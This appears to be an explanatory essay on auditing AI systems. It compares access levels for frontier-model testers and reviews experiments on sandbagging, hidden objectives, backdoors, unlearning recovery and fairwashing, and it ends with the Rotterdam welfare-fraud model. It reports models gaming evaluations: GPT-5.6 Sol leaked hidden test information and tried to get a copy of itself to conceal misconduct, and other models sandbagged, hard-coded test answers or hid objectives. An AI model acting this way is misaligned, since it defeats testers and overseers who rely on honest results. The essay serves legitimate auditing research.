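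$P(\text{sandbagging} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$

is high for the deliberately bad answers and low for the others. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the probe works on questions it was not trained on, the tester can run it during a test of dangerous abilities. A high reading alongside a low score would be a reason to distrust the score.

Such a probe may detect only the instruction to do badly, and so miss a model that does badly without being told to. It also shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. To check whether the model does, the tester can remove the pattern from the activations and see whether the answers improve. This requires permission to change activations as well as read them. Casper and colleagues argue that evidence about why a model behaves well gives stronger assurance than its good behaviour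 alone.

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside testers had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. The evidence for its usefulness came from models whose weights anyone can download.

### Fine-tuning and earlier checkpoints

Safety training often leaves a dangerous ability in place and teaches the model not to use it. A tester with fine-tuning access can try to bring the ability back. Suppose a model scores 20 per cent on a set of laboratory problems, and 70 per cent after the tester fine-tunes it on 100 straightforward answers to unrelated questions. Those answers contain no laboratory knowledge, so the model must have had the ability already. If the tester had instead trained it on thousands of laboratory protocols, the same rise might reflect new knowledge. That result would still matter if users can fine-tune the model, because they could train it the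 same way.

Developers that sell fine-tuning may screen the training examples, which would block many that a tester needs, so Charnock and colleagues list "unfiltered fine-tuning" separately. They also list fine-tuning with a custom loss function. The loss function is the measure of error that training reduces. With a custom one, a tester could train a model to answer dangerous questions while penalising changes to its other behaviour, instead of only supplying examples for it to copy.

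A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from one point in its training. With several, a tester can see when an ability appeared and whether it later seemed to vanish. If a model's score on virology questions halves during safety training while its general biology score stays the same, the tester should suspect that the model still has the knowledge. Apollo Research went further in July 2026 and argued that third-party assessments of whole training runs should become standard. Testers also receive early checkpoints simply because the final model isn't ready, and their results may then not apply to the version the developer releases.

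### Training data and the developer's own tests

Testers can use information about training data to decide what to investigate. If the data include a lot of material on pathogens, testers have reason to investigate a low score on pathogen questions. They can also check whether the data contain the test questions or descriptions of similar tests. Apollo was concerned that the low rates of deception it found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have reflected memorisation or awareness of being tested. Charnock and colleagues describe disclosures ranging from a list of excluded topics, to the proportion of hazardous material that the filters missed, to controlled searches of the data. They found no frontier company that had gone beyond the most basic of these.

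A developer can likewise share its own test results as a bare assurance or as full transcripts. For one evaluation, OpenAI confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A tester who had the methods and sample sizes could judge whether the internal tests were sound. Transcripts would let the tester check whether a low score came from a weak model or a badly run test, and whether the developer had reported results only for the version with safeguards on.

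### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Charnock and colleagues sort these requests into three access levels and match the levels to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Each level in the table includes everything in the level above it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, checkpoints, versions that don't refuse, raw chain of thought, filters on or off | Topics included in and excluded from training, system prompt, statements about internal tests, how the filters work and perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
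| AL2 | Unfiltered fine-tuning, sampling settings, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | How the developer connects the model to tools and data, detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss, full access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

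AL2 lets testers measure models better and recover suppressed abilities, and AL3 also lets them study model internals. Charnock and colleagues think companies could clearly provide AL2 today. They are less consistent about AL1. They describe its testing time as minimal and too short for rerunning tests or designing new ones, yet they set it at 20 business days or more, longer than most testers have had.

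Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels measure how confident an outsider can be in an audit's conclusion. Higher levels apply increasingly to the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor gets | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | An API to several versions, chain of thought, raw output scores, filters on or off, written statements from the company | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
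| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, safety documents, interviews | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine any system or decision | Collusion, or deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
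| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques unknown to the people who designed the checks |

At AAL-1 the auditor mostly takes the company's word for anything outside the tests. At AAL-2 the auditor reruns some of the company's own tests and checks that the model is the one the public gets. AAL-3 extends this to everything the company does, with continuous monitoring. AAL-4 is meant to hold up even if the company is trying to cheat, which is what arms control treaty inspectors assume. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

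The two papers label the same permissions differently. Charnock and colleagues classify raw chain of thought as black-box access. Brundage and colleagues classify it as grey-box but include it in AAL-1, whose model access they call black-box. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box access, while one of Brundage and colleagues' tables lists it as outside-the-box access.

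### What testers have received

Brundage and colleagues report that in the deeper pilots up to January 2026, METR and Apollo used an API, model versions that don't refuse requests, and chains of thought. The testers also received limited internal documents, private assurances from the company and one staff interview. Government institutes received somewhat more. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the filters' design, scores and known weaknesses.

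For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received API access to the final checkpoint, to a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and to the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risk and supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its software for running the model as a programming agent. METR lists no log-probabilities, fine-tuning, gradients or activations, so the access it describes falls short of AL2. It also lists no earlier checkpoints, which are part of AL1.

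METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case it packed code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. The result depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
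|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. METR needed better tasks because the model could exploit the existing ones, and access to the weights would not obviously have helped with that.

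METR also drew on OpenAI's disclosures about incidents during internal use, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught such overt misbehaviour, and it approved of the company's decision not to train against the chain of thought. But it warned that if a later model showed less misbehaviour, the model could either have improved or have learned to avoid detection. METR thought a conventional test before release could not settle which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Later requests have explicitly included the developer's logs.

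METR has also tested models after release. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), it evaluated public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. Testing a public model removes the deadline, but the findings come too late to affect the decision to release it.

### How long testers get

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the testing times that developers and testers had disclosed up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors. Many evaluations are missing because nobody published their length.

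| Model and release | Tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, with access starting four weeks before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
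| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | 8 days, on two pre-release checkpoints |

The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI counted working days. METR said it tested o3 for "only three weeks", yet few of the later tests in the list lasted as long. Under the EU code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Of the tests listed, only the one for GPT-5 came close to that. METR did not say how long it had for GPT-5.6 Sol.

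In a few days, a tester can run existing tests and attack the model by hand, but developing new tests is difficult. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment.

Short testing windows also make rare behaviour harder to find. A tester needs about 30,000 runs, or 6,000 a day over five working days, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing something that happens once in 10,000 runs. Brundage and colleagues report very low request limits, faults that appear only after hours of testing, and developers who change the model partway through. Any of these can use up much of a week.

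More access can partly make up for a short testing period. Charnock and colleagues note that with log-probabilities a tester needs fewer samples. Probes, however, take more time, because each new model has different activations and the tester has to collect examples, train the probe and check it again. Three days of access to activations is therefore of little use to a tester. But a longer testing period can delay the release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

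### The developers' account

Developers say they welcome outside testing but think access should depend on the purpose of the test. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes outsiders who confirm the developer's own assessment, those who test the model with their own methods, and those who supply expertise the developer lacks. A biologist who helps design a test may need no access to the model, while someone rerunning the developer's tests needs a nearly identical model and the exact prompts. For testers who use their own methods, the Forum thinks a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough. It says a version with limited safety training could "potentially" help.

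The Forum would generally give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and weights. OpenAI similarly offers models that are intended or ready for public use by default, and gives deeper access when an evaluation requires it. Developers have real reasons for caution. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a tester could work out details of a model's design from log-probabilities, misuse a version that doesn't refuse requests, or carry knowledge from one company to a competitor. Supervising testers also takes staff time. But a rule of minimum access lets the developer decide what is necessary, and a tester often can't know which document or checkpoint matters before seeing it.

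OpenAI's best argument for limiting hands-on access is that few organisations outside the major developers have the computing infrastructure and expertise to repeat its fine-tuning experiments. Before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested whether an attacker could fine-tune them into a serious biological or cyber threat. Because so few could repeat the work, it did the fine-tuning itself and asked outsiders to review the methods and results over several weeks. Some of their recommendations changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting others. But the Frontier Model Forum itself says that reviewing a method cannot catch errors in carrying it out, so this kind of review depends on the developer having run its experiments properly.

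Developers also control what testers publish. OpenAI's testers sign non-disclosure agreements and submit their publications for approval, which the company says it uses to check confidentiality and accuracy. It offers to pay testers, and the payment never depends on their results. Contract excerpts that OpenAI has published define its confidential information to include the outputs of any unreleased model version and anything a tester discovers by using one. Under that definition, findings from an unfiltered version could stay confidential even after the public version is released.

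OpenAI's review did not lead METR to change its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR understood informally that the company was checking only for confidential material. But METR noted that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Some developers have since granted more access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR researchers access comparable to its employees'. However, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

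## Why is querying a system from outside said to be insufficient?

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box audits, in which auditors can only query a system and see its outputs, can't support the conclusions people want from an audit. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and the outputs don't show why the system produced them. A developer who knows the tests can also change the answers without removing the underlying fault. At the time, the known outside audits of leading models consisted mostly of prompts and answers, with little documentation beyond model cards.

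Google argued the opposite in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum any auditor should get, because it yields evidence about the system itself. Many models that behave differently could share the same training data, description of the training process or diagram of parts. When the social media company X published the structure of its recommendation algorithm, readers learned that about half of a user's content comes from accounts the user doesn't follow, but not how the algorithm would rank any particular post. A black-box test can show that a hiring tool scores two applications differently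 when only the name has changed, whatever the vendor says about how the tool works. Auditors can also reuse black-box tests after the developer changes the model's design, and the tests reveal few trade secrets.

Cen and Alur, however, call this access necessary but not always sufficient. They accept that queries can't reveal what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. So the two papers are closer than they may look, since both accept that a discriminatory or dangerous answer to a query is proof of a problem. It is harder to say what an auditor may conclude when the queries turn up no such answers.

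### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a tester draws $n$ inputs at random from those the system will meet in use, and the system handles all of them correctly. The earlier calculation for rare behaviour also works in reverse. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest failure rate $p$ still compatible with the result is the one that gives such a clean run a 5 per cent chance:

$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$

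After 10,000 clean queries, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce about 30,000 failures. To lower that limit to one expected failure in 100 million uses, the tester would need 300 million clean queries, three times the number of uses.

Even this bound assumes that the test inputs resemble the real ones. Auditors usually write or select their inputs by judgement, so the result depends on what they thought of. The bound also doesn't cover inputs chosen to cause a failure. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible strings of 20 tokens, far too many to test. A model might have a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it misbehave whenever a particular phrase appears. Random queries would almost certainly never include the phrase, but an attacker who knew it could trigger the misbehaviour every time.

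How much this matters depends on what the audit is for. Cen and Alur write a requirement as a function $g$ of the model $f$, which complies if $g(f) \leq 0$. For a rule that two groups' selection rates may differ by at most $\eta$, $g(f)$ is the gap $\Delta$ between the groups' average outputs, minus $\eta$. For a rule that the harm $\ell$ may never exceed $\eta$ on any input in a set $S$,

$g(f) = \max_{x \in S} \ell(f(x), x) - \eta$

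Random samples are good for estimating averages. If an auditor could run 10,000 realistic applicants from each group through the hiring tool described earlier, with its selection rates of 30 and 21 per cent, the estimated gap would be accurate to within about 1.2 percentage points. Random samples are less reliable for estimating a maximum, because a single input that nobody tried can change it.

The objection that auditors can only make a finite number of queries is strongest for tests of worst-case behaviour, which frontier testers usually want to know about, and weak for audits of selection rates. Cen and Alur doubt that an audit under New York's Local Law 144 needs more than black-box access, provided the auditor has applicant records or equally good information about the applicants. Harms auditors can face the worst-case problem too. For example, a rule that the tool must treat any two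 similar applicants similarly applies to every possible pair, so testing a sample of pairs can't prove that the tool complies.

Cen and Alur also treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts with a presumption and abandons it only if the evidence is strong enough. If the auditor presumes that the system complies, queries that turn up no failures do not confirm this, because a statistical test can reject a hypothesis but never prove it. The company then gains nothing by supplying more evidence. If the auditor instead presumes that the system fails more often than 3 times in 10,000, then 10,000 queries without a failure are enough to reject the presumption, and the company has a reason to help the auditor run that many. Local Law 144 calls for enough data to be "statistically significant" without specifying the presumption, so under the usual presumption of compliance, an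 employer has an incentive to release as little as possible.

Queries can show that failures are rare, as long as the test resembles real use, but not that there are none. Auditors can improve on random sampling by choosing each query based on earlier answers, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that people writing prompts by hand have found some of the best attacks on language models. But gradient searches find strings of apparent nonsense that a human would be very unlikely to try. Attackers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running such searches on open models, then using the resulting strings on the closed ones.

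### Testing a model under more stress than users can apply

One response is to modify the model instead of searching for the worst input. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this predicts what a determined attacker could do with prompts.

They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model whose weights Meta has published, and used eight "unlearning" methods to make it forget hazardous biology. Eight checkpoints from each method, plus one model that other researchers had released, made 65 models. They attacked each one in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six changed the activations or the weights. After each attack they gave the model a multiple-choice test on hazardous biology, where guessing scores about 25 per cent. The results for the original model and four of the methods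 were:

| Model | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge, but fine-tuning brought most of it back. For every method that had left the model useful, at most 16 training steps and 128 examples recovered over 30 percentage points, and for six of the eight methods a single step recovered over 25. The examples in the strongest attacks came from biology papers, but the model is unlikely to have learned the answers from them, because tampering hardly improved the original model (top row of the table). Only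 the last method resisted tampering, and its model often had trouble writing fluently.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. Che and colleagues then ran a harder test, using an unpublished prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute that was known only to the team members affiliated with the institute. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 models, so it is a fairly safe way to estimate how much an unknown prompt attack could extract, although the estimate was too low for the other five.

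The comparison may even overstate how well prompting works from outside. Two of the five prompt attacks used gradients to search for the prompt, so a tester with only black-box access could not have run them directly on the model.

A developer could object that the estimate is too high. If customers can't fine-tune the model and nobody steals its weights, perhaps no one will ever get more from representation rerouting than the 28 per cent that prompts extracted. Che and colleagues reply that engineers design structures to withstand much greater loads than they expect. That is a good reason to run the test, but the 66 per cent still measures knowledge the model contains, and its users may be able to reach much less. The figure is a realistic estimate of the danger for models with public weights or a fine-tuning service. For a closed model, it indicates what attackers might extract if such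 attacks ever occur. Che and colleagues also worked with versions of one small model, and larger ones may respond differently.

### When the audited party adapts to the test

A developer that knows which inputs an auditor will use can correct the answers to those inputs and leave the underlying fault alone. Researchers call making an unfair system look fair "fairwashing". In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) demonstrated a version that defeats two popular tools for explaining decisions. LIME makes many altered copies of a person's data and records how the system's output changes. These copies tend to look unlike any real person's data, so Slack and colleagues were able to build a classifier that recognised them. It classified real defendants by race and the altered copies by an irrelevant feature, so LIME attributed the classifier's decisions to the irrelevant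 feature.

A vendor could do the same to an auditor who submits invented job applications, for instance by spotting a burst of nearly identical CVs from one account. Cen and Alur seem to claim the opposite, that human recruiters can behave differently for an auditor, whereas the results of querying an algorithm are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how it would behave in practice. The guarantee holds only if the auditor queries the same system that the employer uses, and if that system can't distinguish an auditor from an applicant. In their discussion of limitations, Cen and Alur list protection against manipulated audits as work still to be done. The system an auditor queries can also differ from the one in use without any intent to deceive, as Wang and colleagues found when they compared chatbots with the matching APIs.

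An auditor who can only query a model may miss a backdoor planted in it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a dishonest contractor who trains a model for a client. In one construction, the contractor makes the model check every input for a digital signature and change its output if the signature is valid. The contractor, who has the secret key, can add a signature to any input by altering it slightly. For everyone else, finding such an input is as hard as forging a signature, so no practical number of queries would reveal the backdoor. An inspector who could read the model might notice the part that checks signatures, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also proved that even access to the weights is not always enough.

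In their other construction, which has no such part to notice, the contractor trains the model in the normal way but tampers with the random numbers that the training method draws. For certain simple kinds of model, and under a common assumption in cryptography, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honest model, even if the inspector has all the weights and the training data. The proof doesn't cover large language models, and it concerns a skilled and deliberate deceiver, but it shows that white-box access can't be guaranteed in general to expose everything a developer has hidden. An auditor who could verify where the random numbers came from could defend against this trick, but that requires information about how the developer trained the model, which the weights don't contain.

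### When the model itself underperforms

A model can also adapt to a test by sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners staged to see whether auditors would notice it. A red team prepared five models. Two performed worse than they could on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger, and the other three did not sandbag. A blue team received the weights of all five and had to identify the sandbagging models.

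For the first 160 person-hours, the blue team could read transcripts, prompt the models and run probes on their activations, but not train them. It classified only one model correctly. It suspected all three honest models and said it was confident that only Cedar, which was sandbagging, was fit for deployment. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model's answers, so its deliberate mistakes looked genuine. The red team had also given some models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, which helped make honest models look suspicious.

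The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on a few correct answers. Training Cedar on a single worked example raised its scores sharply, which revealed that it had been underperforming. The team also correctly judged one of the honest models to be honest. However, it ran out of time to train Oak on hacking exercises, the only tasks on which Oak underperformed, and so lost confidence in its one earlier success. Its final score was two out of five, slightly worse than chance.

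Taylor and colleagues conclude that imitating a weaker model can defeat black-box detection, which supports the case against relying on queries. But the blue team lost even though it had the weights throughout. Its probes correctly pointed to deception in one of the sandbagging models across many tasks, but they also produced false alarms in response to the double negatives, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. In this contest, being able to train the models helped more than being able to look inside them.

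Training was also better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. In later analysis, training on one correct example from the relevant test always restored a sandbagging model's full performance, but honest models sometimes improved too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging. The method requires a correct answer to train on, and the contest used tests with clear right answers. It is less clear how a tester should handle an open-ended task that nobody has solved.

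One contest with one blue team can't establish how often any of these methods works. The red team also trained the models directly to underperform, so the models' chains of thought contained no scheming. A model that decided to sandbag through its own reasoning might be easier to catch, or it might resist the training that exposed these two.

### What outputs leave unexplained

Casper and colleagues also argue that queries show how a system behaves but not why. A tool can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while relying on biased reasoning. An auditor can ask a language model to explain its answer, but such explanations often don't match the computation that produced the answer. And a developer who knows only which inputs a model fails on can train it on those inputs without fixing the cause.

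Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a model gives different answers to conservatives and liberals. By querying the model, the auditor can only collect examples and look for a pattern. Access to activations would let the auditor check whether the model represents the user's politics at all. If no classifier could tell from the activations which side the user had claimed to be on, the model could hardly be tailoring its answers to it. But a capable model will probably represent almost anything a user has just said, and a classifier that finds the information doesn't show that the model uses it.

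Casper and colleagues hope that a thorough understanding of a model's computations would let auditors predict its behaviour for whole classes of inputs, which a finite set of queries can't do. They admit that researchers have managed this only for simple tasks so far. The claim that outputs don't reveal causes is well founded, but experiments on whether auditors can currently find the causes inside the model have had mixed results.

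#### Looking for a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) organised an early contest of this kind, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Reward models have biases, and the researchers trained a language model to exploit them. Its hidden objective was to write whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, even if users would not want it. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

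The three teams that had both the weights and the training data all found the objective. They used behavioural tests, searches of the training data and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can try to name. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not find the objective.

The fourth team lacked both the training data and access to the model's activations, so the contest alone doesn't show which mattered more. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, attributes the other teams' success largely to the samples of training data. If that is right, the contest is better evidence for outside-the-box access than for looking at activations. Four teams and one model are also too few to separate the effect of access from differences in the teams' skill or luck.

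#### AuditBench

A much larger experiment replaced the human teams with an AI investigator that could repeat the search thousands of times. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from made-up documents describing it. Each model was then trained not to confess, using one of two methods, one of which worked noticeably better.

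The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

The most successful tools never touched the model's internals. One had the model continue raw text without the usual chat format, another had it write the user's next message, and a third supplied the opening words of its answer. These tricks helped only when a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for them and passed all the results to the investigator:

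| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None, ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Opening words supplied, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tricks without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Changing activations to make the model more "honest" | 22.3% |

The last row describes the worst of five white-box tools. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The "honesty" tool often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads.

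White-box tools helped with some behaviours and not others. Some models had learned to be sceptical of laws regulating AI. In one of them, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features related to AI governance. With each of two tools that used only queries, the investigator found it in 15 of 16. Another behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers nothing but praise, and no white-box tool helped to find it. But when the investigator made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

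*AuditBench* is the strongest evidence so far against the assumption that auditors find more when they can see inside a model, but it is weaker evidence that public access is enough. The two tools that did best were removing the chat format and having the model write the user's next message. Both count as black-box access, but an ordinary chat window allows neither, so testers would have to ask developers for them. The best tool also had an advantage on models that had learned from documents, where it succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs, presumably because continuing a text resembles the way those models were trained. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

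The white-box tools did poorly partly because of the investigator. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features about programming contests, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues found the same weakness with evidence from queries, and they think it may lessen as agents become more capable. A stronger investigator, or a human specialist, might get more out of the same activations.

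The scoring was also generous, because every model had a hidden behavior and wrong guesses were not penalized as long as one of the ten was right. In the sandbagging contest, the blue team lost mostly because it flagged models that were not sandbagging. A developer would soon stop paying attention to a real auditor who reported ten possible problems with its model when only one was real.

White-box methods have done better when auditors could compare two versions of a model. Sheshadri and colleagues summarise a study in which Minder and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent compare a model's activations from before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that relied on prompts. This method requires an earlier checkpoint as well as the final weights, and it may work best on models with the narrow, recent training that researchers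 use in these experiments. Harmful behaviour that emerges gradually over a whole training run could leave fainter traces.

The experiments support Casper and colleagues' claim that querying a model from outside is insufficient for a rigorous audit, but they don't support every argument in the paper. Testers who could only query a model missed knowledge that a few steps of fine-tuning brought back, and transcripts and prompts didn't reveal that Cedar was sandbagging. Fine-tuning has the best record of the methods that need deeper access. Tools for reading activations have helped in some cases, misled auditors in others, and did worse than well-designed queries in the largest comparison.

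### Why the case for documents also serves harms auditors

Casper and colleagues' argument for outside-the-box access, which includes the developer's code, data and test results, depends less on new techniques. An auditor who knows what the developer has already tested can concentrate on what it hasn't. A fine-tuning test, for example, needs carefully chosen settings, and the developer's own code can save the auditor weeks of work on it. If the developer says it has fixed a problem, an auditor with both versions of the model and the data used for the fix can check the claim.

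Training data also help auditors decide what to test for. Researchers who searched widely used datasets found hateful and sexual material, including images of child abuse, that the people who assembled the datasets had overlooked. With queries alone, the researchers would have had to guess what to ask for. Information about training methods helps too. If a developer trained its system on ratings from an unrepresentative group of people, an auditor knows which groups' interests the system may neglect and can test for that first.

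This applies to hiring tools and medical scores as much as to frontier models. Obermeyer and colleagues could not have learned from the health-risk score's weights, or from a million queries, that its developer had chosen costs as a stand-in for need.

Harms auditors also have a legal reason to want documents. Cen and Alur note that under much of US law, blame depends partly on intent, and an audit that relies on queries can't establish what a developer knew or why it made a choice. It also doesn't give a rejected applicant the reasons for the rejection. Casper and colleagues add that developers who expect to hand over their records may take fewer risks.

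Documents describe how people made a system, but the finished system may behave differently, which is the weakness Cen and Alur started from. A company also writes its own documents and can leave things out. But auditors can check the documents by querying the system. If a vendor claims in its manual that a hiring tool ignores postcodes, an auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode. If the scores differ, the manual is wrong. The auditor would then want the vendor's internal test results, to find out whether anyone there already knew.

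## Can either kind of evidence answer the other community's question?

Harms auditors have occasionally obtained a model itself, and frontier testers have begun to receive records of how models behaved in use. A few of these cases are documented well enough to show how much each kind of evidence helps answer the other community's question.

### What Rotterdam's model file showed

From 2017 to 2021 the city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model used 315 facts about each person, including age, sex, languages and caseworkers' comments, to compute a score between 0 and 1. Each year officials investigated roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores. Inspectors went into some of their homes, and small errors led to cuts in benefits or large repayment demands.

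Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom that worked with the magazine WIRED, sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries to learn about systems like this. Only Rotterdam handed over the model file, along with the source code, a list of variables and its own evaluations. The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. But the file used to make the charts accidentally included the actual rows of training data, without names or postcodes.

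With the model and a set of people to run it on, Lighthouse Reports could test one characteristic at a time. To test the effect of sex, the journalists made two copies of the data, set everyone in one copy to female and everyone in the other to male, and scored both. The average effect of a characteristic $g$ is then

$\delta = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} [f(x_i, g=1) - f(x_i, g=0)]$

where $f$ is the model and $x_i$ is everything else about person $i$. Being female raised the average score by almost 0.02 and made a person 1.25 times as likely to land in the high-risk group, which was the top tenth of scores. The actual women in the data scored only 0.01 higher than the actual men, so other differences between them had been hiding part of the effect.

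The same comparison gave the opposite result for parents. They were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of 1.7, but when only parenthood changed, the factor for a parent of one child was 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other things that parents had in common. Having poor rather than good Dutch made a person 2.22 times as likely to be in the high-risk group. The Netherlands Institute of Human Rights regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination by origin, so this result mattered legally even without evidence of what happened to anyone.

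The training data explained some of the model's weaknesses. Age had by far the most influence on the score, yet the data included only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample. The source code contained a script to check whether some groups were over-represented among the high scorers. Rotterdam confirmed that it had never used the script, though it said other internal tests had found bias and led it to suspend the model.

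In its main tests, Lighthouse ran invented people through the model and compared their scores. An auditor with unlimited black-box access could have done the same, although Lighthouse describes its work as taking the algorithm apart from the inside. The practical advantage of having the model file was independence from the city, which couldn't limit the number of queries, swap the model for another version or treat the journalists' queries differently from real cases.

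### What it could not show

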